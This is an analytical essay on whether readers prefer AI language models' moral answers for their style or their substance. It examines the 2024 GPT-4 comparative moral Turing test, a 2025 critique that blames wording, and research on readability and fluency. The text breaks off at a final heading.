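# Style or substance: why people rate AI moral answers above human ones

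## Style, content and the comparative moral Turing test

People who read answers to moral questions without knowing who wrote them often rate the answers of AI language models above those of other people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that American adults judged the unnamed author of answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 to be more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the unnamed university students who wrote the human answers. According to *Scientific American*, 900 people rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as more moral and trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist.

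The preference for AI answers is common but not universal. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used older models and found that the preference depended on the type of question. Readers agreed more with the AI's answers on dilemmas that involve harming someone with one's own hands, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They showed no clear preference on less personal dilemmas and agreed more with the human answers on questions with no moral stakes.

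A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers usually train the model further on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, which pushes it towards the kind of answer people like. This second round of training may have rewarded good reasons, but it may just as well have rewarded pleasing prose.

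There are therefore two rival explanations of the readers' preference. One is that the models give better moral reasons than the people they are compared with. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, holds a strong form of this view. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?* he calls the moral reasoning of language models "way better" than the average human's. The other explanation is that the models write in a way that makes ordinary reasons look better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the GPT-4 experiment, makes this claim in its title. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the dispute is about how much of the preference each accounts for.

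Kasat, Singh and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, ask whether language models reason morally or only sound as if they do. The dispute over reader ratings is different because it concerns the text itself, not how it was produced. A model could give a sound reason without understanding it, so readers could still be rating AI answers higher for their substance.

### The moral Turing test and its comparative version

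In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine. The machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). The judge restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine counts as a moral agent by this test if the judge cannot identify it more often than chance. The test is attractive because nobody has to settle which ethical theory is correct before running it.

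The weakness of the moral Turing test is that it rewards machines for resembling people. Judges would soon identify a machine whose answers were consistently more considerate than a person's, and it would fail because its answers were better. The test could also pass a machine that makes too many mistakes. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, point out that a machine which passes for human may be as fallible as humans are, and that people who depend on robots have reason to want something more reliable.

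Allen and his co-authors therefore proposed a comparative moral Turing test. The judge decides whether one of two agents is less moral than the other, instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if it is not judged the less moral one. In an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4 passed a modified version of this test. It then failed the original kind because the same readers, once told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, could usually tell which.

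Experiments with language models changed the proposed test in a way that matters a good deal for the question of style. In the version that Allen, Varner and Zinser described, the judge compares descriptions of what two agents did, with identifying details removed, and neither agent need have written the description. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm likewise present the moral test as a way to examine principles for judging right action "rather than" what they call "skills of articulation". In the experiments, the judge reads text that the machine composed itself, so its skill of articulation can affect the judgment.

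Passing the comparative moral Turing test shows that certain readers, given certain texts and a certain question, did not prefer the human's answers. Some philosophers think a reaction of this sort can be what matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* sets out three readings of Turing's original game. On one, which it attributes to Diane Proudfoot, a machine thinks if the people playing react to it as a thinking thing. Another treats success as thinking-like behaviour that leaves nothing further to ask, and the third treats it as evidence about what the machine can imitate. There is also a continuing dispute about the moral version. Einar Duenger Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Proudfoot took up the contrast with Turing's test in 2024, and Bohn published a reply the following year.

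However one reads Turing, a reader's approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Speaking to UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguished moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A comparative test samples only performance, and only a little of it, since the reader normally sees one answer to each question. Some faults appear only when several answers are compared. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the two forms of the question were logically identical. Each "no" might come with a persuasive paragraph, and a reader who saw only that paragraph could not tell that the model had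 also answered "no" to the opposite question.

### What counts as style and what counts as content

Style means the features of wording that can change while the verdict and reasons stay the same: vocabulary, sentence length, grammar, tone and layout. Moral content is an answer's verdict on whether an act is wrong or what someone should do, along with the reasons and considerations it contains and the advice based on them. MINT Research Lab, a group at Johns Hopkins University that studies how machines handle normative questions, similarly divides good reasoning into noticing what matters, connecting reasons to features of the case, and turning reasons into verdicts. It also includes coherence between judgments, which a single answer can't show.

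Perceived quality is how readers rate an answer or its author on traits such as morality, trustworthiness and intelligence. It does not measure whether the reasoning is sound, and it varies with how researchers ask. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed people advice from GPT-4 and from Appiah. Those who saw both side by side chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases. People who instead rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale gave the two sources scores that did not differ detectably.

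Two answers from the GPT-4 experiment show how the definitions apply. Both concern a man who wants money for drugs, follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that this was wrong because the man "hurt an innocent man", whether or not he pulled the trigger, and that his intentions were bad from the start. GPT-4 wrote that he violated the passerby's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm". The verdicts are the same, but GPT-4's prose is more formal, which is a difference in style. The reasons also differ, since the student faults the man's motive while GPT-4 cites a right and a further bad consequence. A reader who prefers GPT-4's answer could be responding to its style, its reasons or both.

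### Four features that fall on both sides

Some features resist sorting, because the same device can be mere wording in one sentence and carry a reason in the next.

The most obvious difference between answers is length. For *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on fables, people rated the morals that several models had drawn from the stories. In one example, all the models' morals were correct and close in meaning to the original, but readers favoured the more detailed and discursive versions. The researchers suspect that readers were comparing the morals with one another, although they were told to judge each separately. Extra words that add no meaning are style, but extra words can also add content. If "he shot the dog" becomes "he shot the dog, which was asleep and had threatened nobody", the added words rule out self-defence, so cutting them for brevity would remove part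 of the argument.

Hedging can also be either style or content. If someone writes that wearing a T-shirt to a funeral is "arguably" disrespectful, deleting the adverb makes the advice blunter but, in most contexts, doesn't change it. If they write that it is disrespectful unless the family asked for casual dress, the "unless" clause limits the verdict. Social conventions bind people only under certain conditions, so those limits may be the most important part of the answer. Aharoni and colleagues cut phrases such as "in my opinion" from both sets of answers so that readers would attend to content rather than form. That was reasonable, since nearly all of GPT-4's answers began with the phrase. But a writer who thinks funeral dress is a matter of taste may use "in my opinion" to say how far the verdict binds anyone else, and then the phrase is part of the content.

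Style and content are harder to separate in moral vocabulary. "Autonomy" is a formal word, and a reader may be impressed by it without asking what it adds. One check is to replace it with plain words, such as "the gunman took away the passerby's power to decide what to do." If the point survives, the word itself was style. But the student's answer didn't make that point. Saying that the man hurt someone is a complaint about harm, while saying that he overrode someone's choice identifies a wrong that would remain even if the victim were unharmed. So in this pair of answers, "autonomy" both makes the wording more formal and adds a reason. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content may be hard to separate even conceptually, because readers use word choice to work out what a message means and therefore how good it is.

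A new reason is by definition new content, but style can distort how many reasons an answer seems to give. An answer in three bullet points may make one point three times, saying that the gunman threatened the man's life, endangered his safety and exposed him to violence. The layout then makes an ordinary argument look thorough. A plain sentence without bullet points can contain two separate reasons, as the student's did when it mentioned harm and motive. More reasons also don't always make an answer better. May's example in UAB Reporter is that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. An answer that cited the day of the week as a reason would have more content than its rival and be worse for it.

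Therefore, no list of features can settle in advance what belongs to style. In practice, a particular change to an answer is stylistic if the answer still gives the same verdict, for the same reasons, in the same range of cases. Someone has to read the sentence to judge this, because counting words, hedges or moral terms is not enough.

### Why one comparison cannot divide the gap

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let Y(style, content) stand for the average rating that a given group of readers would give to answers with that style and that content. An experiment that sets natural AI answers against natural human answers measures this difference:

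observed gap = Y(AI style, AI content) − Y(human style, human content)

Style and content both change when a model's answer is compared with a person's, because each writes their own content in their own style. An experimenter has to create the two mixed combinations, which are the human's reasons in the model's prose and the model's reasons in the human's prose.

The observed gap is compatible with any value of the second of these, Y(human style, AI content), from the rating of the human answers up to the rating of the untouched AI answers. If it equaled the AI answers' rating, putting the model's reasons into human prose would not lower their rating, and the gap would be due to content. If it equaled the human answers' rating, the model's reasons would rate no higher than the human's when both were in human prose, and the gap would appear only with the change of style.

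This problem is called confounding. A confound is a difference between two sets of answers that varies together with the difference under study and could produce the result by itself. Style is the confound if the question is whether AI gives better reasons, and content is the confound if the question is how polished prose affects ratings. Recruiting ten times as many readers would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from style and how much from content. Hiding the source does not separate them either, because readers still see the wording. To measure each effect, researchers have to create the missing combinations of style and content or find a substitute for them, and the four features above show where that can go wrong. For example, if an editor rewrites an AI answer in a human style and drops an "unless", the new text no longer has the AI's content, and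 its rating belongs to a different Y.

Factors other than style and moral reasoning may also affect the ratings. Readers may prefer answers that match the verdict they already hold. The Decoder reports that in research on GPT models by Danica Dillion and colleagues, evaluators also agreed more often with the AI's assessments than with those of other people. The human writers may have been weak, since a gap between GPT-4 and students on an introductory philosophy course depends on the students as much as on GPT-4. Readers' beliefs about who or what wrote an answer can also affect ratings. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with judgments they believed to be a machine's, whether or not a machine had written them.

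## The 2024 experiment in which people preferred GPT-4's moral answers

The dispute began in April 2024, when Eyal Aharoni, a psychologist at Georgia State University, and eight colleagues published the experiment in *Scientific Reports*. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models, so the result is a poor guide to how today's systems compare with people. It still matters because *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* uses it as the starting point for its argument about wording.

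Aharoni told Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, that his laboratory chose moral reasoning because it seemed the ability most likely to have remained uniquely human. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered their predictions that readers who didn't know the source would rate GPT-4's answers above the human ones and would be unable to tell which were GPT-4's. The readers did rate GPT-4's answers higher, but they could tell which ones were GPT-4's.

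### The ten pairs of answers

The researchers took ten short scenarios from earlier work on whether psychopathic offenders can recognise moral wrongs. Five describe moral transgressions, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, punching a pizza delivery boy or shooting a dog. These typically harm someone, and people condemn them whatever the authorities say. The other five describe conventional transgressions, which break a social rule but usually harm nobody, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

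The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained "in a few sentences" why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then looked for the best answers. Each answer had to be at least 150 characters long, address the question and give at least one moral reason, and the raters also scored its quality and how far they agreed with it. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same question but kept its first answer each time, reasoning that its training on human text had already been a long process of selection.

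The experiment therefore compared the best answers from a class with GPT-4's first attempts. This makes the result more impressive, because careless answers from a few students can't explain it. But the raters could only choose from answers by beginners in philosophy, and the best of those 68 may still be well below what a practised writer would produce. Aharoni told Dolan he would like to repeat the comparison with philosophy professors.

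The readers were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and they matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish, leaving the 299 reported in the article's abstract. Another 13 failed attention or comprehension checks, so the analysis covers 286. Most had little recent experience talking to language models.

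Each reader saw all ten pairs of answers, side by side and without authors' names. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, by choosing one of the two or "no preference". The researchers had not yet mentioned AI. When they then asked who had written the passages, only seven people suggested a machine, while 153, just over half, guessed undergraduates. Prejudice for or against computers can therefore hardly explain the ratings.

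### What the researchers evened out and what they left

Aharoni and colleagues knew that the form of the answers might sway readers and tried to limit its influence. GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to answer "as directly as possible" and in no more than 600 characters. They corrected grammatical errors in both sets using Grammarly and their own judgment, and removed phrases like "in my opinion". They also varied the line spacing to make differences in length less obvious.

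These steps narrowed the gap in style but didn't close it. GPT-4's final answers were a quarter longer than the students', averaging 405 characters to their 324. Even its shortest answer, at 331 characters, was longer than the average student's. A grammar checker also removes mistakes without changing how educated or formal a writer sounds, so a student's "hurt" was left unchanged and compared with GPT-4's "violation".

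The researchers deliberately left some of this difference in place, because people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely set a word count, and a tighter limit might have produced text unlike anything GPT-4 normally writes. This suited the experiment's purpose, which was to learn how people react to the advice they actually get from a machine, including its prose. But it makes the experiment a poor test of whether the machine's reasons are better, and much of the later argument comes from using it that way.

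### How large the preference was

For each of the ten pairs of answers, choosing GPT-4's counted as −1, choosing the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0. A reader's total could range from −10, if they always chose GPT-4, to +10, if they always chose the student.

score = (pairs won by the student) − (pairs won by GPT-4)

A score of −3 therefore means that GPT-4 won three more pairs than the students did. A reader could get this score by choosing GPT-4 in three pairs and having no preference in the other seven, or by choosing GPT-4 six times, the student three times and neither once. If undecided pairs are split equally between the two sides, GPT-4 gets 6.5 of the ten pairs in both cases.

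The median reader had a score of −3 on intelligence, the largest gap of all. The other medians that Aharoni and colleagues report are smaller, and three are zero:

| Quality | Median score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −3 | < .001 |
| Rational | −2 | < .001 |
| Agreement with the answer | −2 | < .001 |
| Trustworthy | −1 | < .001 |
| Virtuous | −1 | < .001 |
| A better person | −1 | < .001 |
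| Fair | −1 | < .001 |
| Biased (reversed) | 0 | .046 |
| Emotional (reversed) | 0 | .056 |
| Compassionate | 0 | .877 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if readers had no real preference. Running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one difference will look reliable by chance, so the researchers counted a difference as reliable only when p was below .005. The last three rows do not meet that threshold. "Reversed" means that the researchers treated seeming biased or emotional as a fault. Scores on that question are so close to zero that this choice hardly affects the total, even if some emotion is appropriate when a man shoots a dog.

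Averaging each reader's ten scores gives an overall measure of perceived quality, and its median was −1.40. This means that on a typical question GPT-4 led by about 5.7 pairs in ten to 4.3, with the undecided pairs split evenly. This margin is small, but the researchers describe the effect as large (r = −0.64). This r is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of readers (−10.88 ÷ √286), so it is large when most readers lean the same way, even if each leans only a little. Most people in the sample somewhat preferred GPT-4's answers, but few can have found them better nearly every time.

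All 286 participants read the same twenty answers, ten from GPT-4 and ten from students. The results are good evidence that other Americans would also prefer these GPT-4 answers to these student answers. They are much weaker evidence that people would prefer new answers from GPT-4, because its answers can vary from one request to the next. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that later experiments use multiple answers, question wordings and models.

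### Whether GPT-4 was recognised for its quality

When the readers later had to identify the computer's answer in each pair, the median reader was correct on about seven pairs out of ten, and 80.1% of readers were correct more than half the time. The 80.1% is a share of readers, though Dolan reports it as 80% of cases. About 71% of all individual guesses were correct.

Aharoni told Dolan that readers could recognise the AI because it was "too good". In *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Reynolds (2024) points out that similarities in structure, word choice and length could equally have revealed the AI. The readers' accounts partly support her suggestion. When the researchers asked how the two kinds of answer had differed, 70.28% ticked word choice and the same percentage ticked length. Fewer ticked how emotional the explanation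 was (58%), how rational it was (48%), or the variety of reasons (about 40%).

These percentages don't show why readers preferred GPT-4's answers. Readers were asked how the answers differed, not why one was better, and they responded after learning about the AI, when they had been looking for signs of a machine. A reader could have noticed GPT-4's longer words but preferred its answer for the reasons it gave. The researchers also tried to classify readers' free comments under headings such as "formal vs. casual". Their two raters agreed well enough only on whether a comment called the AI more rational or more emotional, so the comments don't give a usable count of how many people noticed the formality.

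A comparison between the two kinds of scenario counts slightly against Aharoni's "too good" explanation. If readers recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, they should have spotted it most easily where they liked it most. They liked it more on the moral transgressions but were a little better at spotting it on the conventional ones, where about 73% of guesses were correct, against 70%. The difference is small and could be due to the particular ten scenarios the researchers used, but it suggests that readers recognised GPT-4 at least partly by something other than what they liked about it.

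### The robbery pair, phrase by phrase

The article prints only one pair of answers in full, the one about the gunpoint robbery. Both answers have three sentences, and the student's has 46 words to GPT-4's 58, so their relative length is fairly typical. Not all the differences in detail favour GPT-4's answer.

Some of the differences are plainly in wording. GPT-4 gives its verdict in a separate sentence, "This act is wrong", while the student goes straight on to a reason with "because". GPT-4 introduces its last point with "Additionally" and then adds a redundant "further". Neither word is needed for the argument, although they help signal a new point. The student connects the motive to the robbery with a dash. GPT-4 also uses 14 words of eight letters or more, twice as many as the student. This is probably a habit of such models. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*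 compares political messages by language models and by people, and also reports that the models' texts are longer and contain more long words.

The two answers also give different reasons. The student objects to the man's motive, while GPT-4 appeals to autonomy and to the wider harm of the drug money. The student also says that "whether or not he pulled the trigger" the man has affected his victim immensely, which answers an obvious excuse, that nobody was shot. GPT-4's answer has no equivalent remark.

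GPT-4's answer also keeps closer to the facts than the student's. In the description printed with the pair, the man only follows a passerby and holds him at gunpoint. The student says he robs "a hard-working person", but the description mentions neither a completed robbery nor the victim's work habits, which wouldn't make a robbery better or worse anyway. GPT-4 also writes of "stolen money", but its main charge is that the man threatens the passerby's life, which the description supports. A careful reader could reasonably prefer GPT-4's answer for this reason rather than for its polish.

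But polished writing can also hide a weak step in an argument. According to GPT-4's answer, the man's intention to buy drugs "contributes to the negative consequences of his actions". An intention isn't a consequence, and it does no damage until he acts on it. The intended point is presumably that buying the drugs would cause more harm. The student's remark that the man's intentions were "wrong from the beginning" is blunter and easier to defend, because it treats the motive only as a reason to blame him.

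Several phrases could reflect a difference of either style or substance. GPT-4's "right to safety" may be a formal way of saying that one shouldn't endanger people, in which case the student has already made the point by calling the victim innocent. Or it may be a separate claim, like the one about autonomy, that doesn't depend on actual harm. The two remarks about addiction are also ambiguous. "Just to feed his addiction" sounds contemptuous, while "a cycle of addiction and harm" sounds clinical. They may differ only in tone, or they may reflect a real disagreement about whether addiction makes the robber worse or makes him another victim.

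The student's phrase "affected the other man immensely" is the clearest example of how style could produce a gap in ratings. The student's point is good, because having a gun pointed at you is terrifying even if it never goes off. But "affected" is a vague verb for terror, and a hurried reader may give the student no credit for the idea. A better writer with the same reason might have earned a higher rating.

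On this reading, neither answer clearly has the better reasons. GPT-4's answer follows the case more closely and considers more people, while the student's addresses an excuse and is clearer about motive. If most of the pairs were like this one, readers who regularly preferred GPT-4 were probably responding in part to its prose. But one pair can't establish that, and the researchers may have printed this one because it was short or easy to follow. The article reports preferences by question and by type of scenario, not by pair, so it's unclear how many readers preferred GPT-4's answer even here.

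### What each explanation predicts

The ten questions offer another way to compare the explanations, because style and content might be expected to affect some ratings more than others.

The table roughly matches what we would expect if readers were responding to style. GPT-4 should do best on intelligence and rationality, because long words and tidy sentences are signs of education. It should have a smaller advantage on virtue and fairness, which a large vocabulary doesn't demonstrate, though readers may give an author who seems clever some credit for other good qualities. It should have no advantage on compassion, since formal prose is seldom warm.

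Suppose instead that readers were responding to content. People who give better reasons should seem more intelligent and rational, and readers should agree with them more, which also happened. This explanation is also compatible with GPT-4's lack of an advantage on compassion. If the robbery answers are typical, the student focused on what had happened to the victim while GPT-4 argued from rights and consequences, and even good arguments about rights don't necessarily sound compassionate.

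The ratings of moral traits slightly favour the style explanation. If GPT-4's answers were better as moral reasoning, one might expect the largest gaps on the moral questions, yet the median was −1 for virtue and −3 for intelligence. But both answers condemn the robber, which gives readers little evidence of whether either author is a good person. Readers may therefore have marked "no preference" on virtue even where they thought one answer was much better reasoned.

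Readers had to say which answer they agreed with more, so someone who agreed with both may well have chosen the one that put the point better. Style could therefore have affected even the agreement question, where content would seem to matter most. On the conventional scenarios, the student and GPT-4 may also have reached different verdicts, since sensible people could disagree about, for example, whether it is wrong for a man to wear a skirt to the office. Readers might then have chosen the answer that matched their own opinion.

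None of the ten questions asked which answer was better written, though this would have helped. Clarity and grammar appeared only in the later list of differences, when readers already knew that a machine had written one of the answers. If readers had rated the prose before learning this, the researchers could at least have checked whether people still found GPT-4 more trustworthy when they thought both answers were equally well written.

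The difference between moral and conventional scenarios initially seems to support content as the explanation. On a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favor GPT-4, Aharoni and colleagues report a median preference of −0.90 for the moral transgressions and −0.40 for the conventional ones. If GPT-4 wrote in much the same style throughout, style alone shouldn't have made the preference twice as large in one set as in the other. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral verdicts in a more impartial and nuanced way than the students did. Reynolds suggests nearly the reverse, that grave wrongs lend themselves to black-and-white explanations, which AI may be better at producing.

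Style is another possible explanation. A solemn tone suits a statement that a gunman violated someone's autonomy, but it sounds faintly ridiculous when the subject is a man eating with his fingers. People could therefore give GPT-4 more credit for its answer about the robbery than for its answer about the restaurant, even if its reasons were equally good in both.

The researchers do not conclude that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They compare it to psychopaths, who, in a phrase they borrow, "know the words but not the music". As evidence, they cite its high ratings for rationality and the fact that it did not outscore the students on emotion or compassion. But the comparison goes further than the data support, because readers found GPT-4 about as compassionate as the students, and a psychopath's answers would presumably seem less compassionate.

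### The proposal to use pictures

In their discussion of limits, Aharoni and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the influence of style from that of content. They write that word choice and length may have helped readers identify the AI, but that readers may also have used the content. They think the two may be hard to separate even in principle. For example, a reader has to decide from the wording whether "right to safety" is a new reason at all.

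They suggest that later experiments match the answers more closely in features such as length, or perhaps avoid language by collecting moral responses in another form, such as illustrations. A drawing could show the passerby's fear, perhaps better than the student's word "affected" did. But it is hard to draw a right, or an exception to a rule about funeral dress, so drawings would leave out many of the reasons. Drawings also have their own style. If an image generator made the machine's pictures and undergraduates drew theirs by hand, the judges would again be comparing polished work with amateur work.

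## The 2025 critique that attributed the preference to wording

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a peer-reviewed reply to the GPT-4 experiment that had appeared in the same journal. The title makes the causal claim that readers think language models are morally superior because of the language the models use. The abstract gives no evidence for this claim and only summarizes the original experiment in terms that both sides of the dispute could accept.

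The term "stylistic language" is also broad. It could cover short sentences, long words, a varied vocabulary or a confident opening, and these may not all affect ratings in the same direction. To support the title, someone would have to pick a feature, show by counting that GPT-4's answers have more of it than the students' do, and then show by experiment that it raises ratings when the reasons stay the same. Psychologists ran several relevant experiments long before language models could write moral advice.

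### How hard the robbery answers are to read

A readability score is a number computed from word and sentence length that estimates how hard a text is to read. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best known in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Flesch described scores from 60 to 70 as standard and from 30 to 50 as difficult. Word length matters much more than sentence length in this formula. Adding a syllable to every second word lowers the score by about 42 points, while adding ten words to every sentence lowers it by about 10.

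In the pair of robbery answers from Aharoni and colleagues, each answer has three sentences. By a hand count, the student's has 46 words and 66 syllables, and GPT-4's has 58 words and 100 syllables.

student: 206.835 − 1.015 × (46 ÷ 3) − 84.6 × (66 ÷ 46) ≈ 70

GPT-4: 206.835 − 1.015 × (58 ÷ 3) − 84.6 × (100 ÷ 58) ≈ 41

The student's answer is therefore at the easy end of Flesch's standard range, and GPT-4's is in the middle of the difficult range. Of the 28.5 points between them, about 24.5 come from GPT-4's longer words and 4 from its longer sentences.

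Both texts are shorter than the 100-word samples for which Flesch designed the formula, so one extra syllable would lower the student's score by almost two points. But the student's text would need about sixteen extra syllables to score as low as GPT-4's, so a small counting error can't explain the gap.

The formula's bigger weakness is that it measures only the length of words and sentences. Reversing the word order would make the text unreadable without changing the score. GPT-4's opening sentence, "This act is wrong", has only four words, which lowers the answer's average sentence length. Replacing the full stop after it with a colon would cut GPT-4's score from 41 to about 32, though hardly anyone would find the answer harder to follow. The formula also doesn't measure how difficult the ideas are. It treats "right", with one syllable, as easier than "hard-working", with three, even though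 people argue about what a right is and seldom about what hard work is.

### Whether GPT-4's vocabulary is richer

Researchers often measure the variety of a vocabulary with the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. If "man" and "man's" count as different words, the student used 36 different words out of 46 and GPT-4 used 42 out of 58. By this measure the student's vocabulary is slightly more varied, the opposite of what one would expect if readers preferred GPT-4's answer for its rich vocabulary.

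| Measure | Student | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch reading ease | 70 | 41 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Type-token ratio, first 46 words | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Average letters per word | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Share of words with eight or more letters | 15% | 24% |

Length explains part of the difference in variety. A text has to reuse words like "the" and "of" as it gets longer, so its ratio tends to fall. Cutting GPT-4's answer to its first 46 words narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

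The remaining gap is also misleading. Fifteen of GPT-4's sixteen repetitions are small grammatical words such as "the", "to" and "is", and the other is "passerby's". The student repeats "act", "wrong" and "man". A reader who noticed any repetition would probably notice the student's, so the ratio gives the better score to the answer that may well sound more repetitive. It also counts common and rare words equally.

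Average word length differs between the two answers in the expected direction, but by less than half a letter. The share of long words shows the difference better. Neither measure accounts for how familiar a word is. "Beginning", for example, is longer than "autonomy" but more familiar. How often each word occurs in ordinary English would be a better measure of sophisticated vocabulary.

### Easy prose and impressive prose

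Readers may prefer answers that are easy to read, or they may treat long, formal words as a sign of education and give the author credit for it. Both explanations concern style, but they predict opposite results for the robbery pair. Readers should favor the student's answer if they prefer easy reading, and GPT-4's if formal vocabulary impresses them. Almost any result would fit the claim that style drives the ratings unless the claim specifies which explanation applies.

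Nobody can check this on the robbery answers alone without ratings for individual pairs. But if the other nine pairs resemble the robbery pair, readers generally preferred the harder text. In that case, its difficulty is unlikely to explain the preference and may have lowered its ratings.

A defender of the easy-prose explanation could reasonably reply that a readability score is a poor guide to processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read. Long words are less of an obstacle in a well-organized answer, so GPT-4's separate verdict and signposting may have made its answer easier to follow than its score of 41 suggests.

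Researchers could find out how easy each answer was to read by timing readers or asking them. The 2024 experiment came closest to this in its final list of differences, where 39.5% of readers ticked clarity, but the question didn't ask which answers were clearer. On the same list, 37.4% ticked grammar, although the researchers had already corrected the grammar of both sets. Perhaps the corrections missed something, but some readers may have used "grammar" loosely to mean that one answer sounded more formal.

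### Long words and the appearance of intelligence

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether long words make a writer seem clever in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In his first experiment, 71 Stanford undergraduates read extracts from personal statements by applicants to a graduate programme in English literature. They decided whether to admit each applicant and said how confident they were. In some extracts, Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, and in others he had replaced only some of them. The students were less favourable to applicants the more long words the extract contained.

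This design comes much closer than any syllable count to testing the claim in the 2025 title, because it changes the words while trying to keep the message the same. But the longest synonym in a thesaurus is often slightly wrong, so the students may have marked applicants down for misusing words rather than for using long ones.

Oppenheimer dealt with this objection by replacing the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Any clumsiness from the thesaurus was now in the easier version, yet readers still judged its author more intelligent. Readers also judged the author of a Descartes passage more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations. In another experiment, Oppenheimer changed only the typeface, and readers thought less of the author when the text was hard to read, which is hard to explain by any difference in content.

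If Oppenheimer's penalty applied to GPT-4's answers, their long words should have made the author seem less intelligent. But GPT-4 had its largest lead on intelligence. Either the penalty doesn't apply to prose like GPT-4's, or something else in the answers, possibly their reasoning, outweighed it.

The penalty may apply only weakly here. Oppenheimer studied needlessly long words, and some of GPT-4's long words are necessary. "Additionally" could be "also", and "perpetuates" could be "keeps going", but no shorter single word means the same as "autonomy". The readers also differed. Oppenheimer's were students at a selective university, who read a lot of academic prose. The Americans in the GPT-4 experiment averaged 47 years old, and only about half had a bachelor's degree or higher. They may have been more willing to take formal English as a sign of intelligence, or may have seen less of it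 used badly.

Oppenheimer's experiments don't rule out the impressive-prose explanation, but they do mean that its defenders need an experiment showing that formal, well-chosen words raise an answer's ratings when its reasons stay the same.

He also found that when a page was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers stopped blaming the writer and even overcorrected in the writer's favour. People can apparently discount an impression once they see that its cause has nothing to do with the author's ability. In the GPT-4 experiment, almost nobody suspected while rating the answers that a machine had written any of them. Readers who knew that a program produces formal prose without effort might give the program less credit for sounding educated, although they might also have other reasons for marking a machine down.

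### Ease of reading and judgments of right and wrong

In *Easy on the Mind, Easy on the Wrongdoer* (2009), Simon Laham, Adam Alter and Geoffrey Goodwin studied moral judgment directly, rather than ratings of an author's intelligence. They varied how easy descriptions of moral violations were to process, and found that people judged a violation less wrong when its description was unexpectedly easy to process. The usual interpretation is that ease produces a mildly positive feeling, which readers mistake for a reaction to the act.

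The easy text in this experiment described the wrongdoing, whereas GPT-4 and the students wrote arguments about it, so the result doesn't show that fluent moral advice is more convincing. If the effect carried over, an easily read answer about the robbery would make the robbery seem a little less wrong. Both answers condemn the robber, so fluency would slightly weaken the argument.

Other research on fluency suggests an effect in the opposite direction. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements about which city is in which country. People were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out clearly from the background. By the same logic, a fluent claim that the gunman violated someone's rights should seem more likely to be true.

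Fluency could therefore make a reader more inclined to believe an argument against the robber but less inclined to condemn him. We don't know which effect is stronger when the reader sees both the act and the argument, and we can't find out from research on either effect alone. If the verdict were that an act is acceptable, both effects would help the answer. For example, a fluent argument that wearing a T-shirt to a funeral is acceptable would seem more credible, and the act would seem less objectionable.

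Later work also gives some reason to be cautious about fluency effects in general. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues reported that 40 students did better on misleading mathematical puzzles when the puzzles appeared in a font that was hard to read. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Solving a puzzle is a different task from judging intelligence or moral wrongness, so this isn't a failed replication of the experiments on those judgments. But it shows that a striking result about fonts from one small sample can disappear when many more people take part. Laham, Alter and Goodwin's finding needs to be retested with many more people before anyone uses it to explain ratings of AI advice.

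### Harder arguments that persuade equally well

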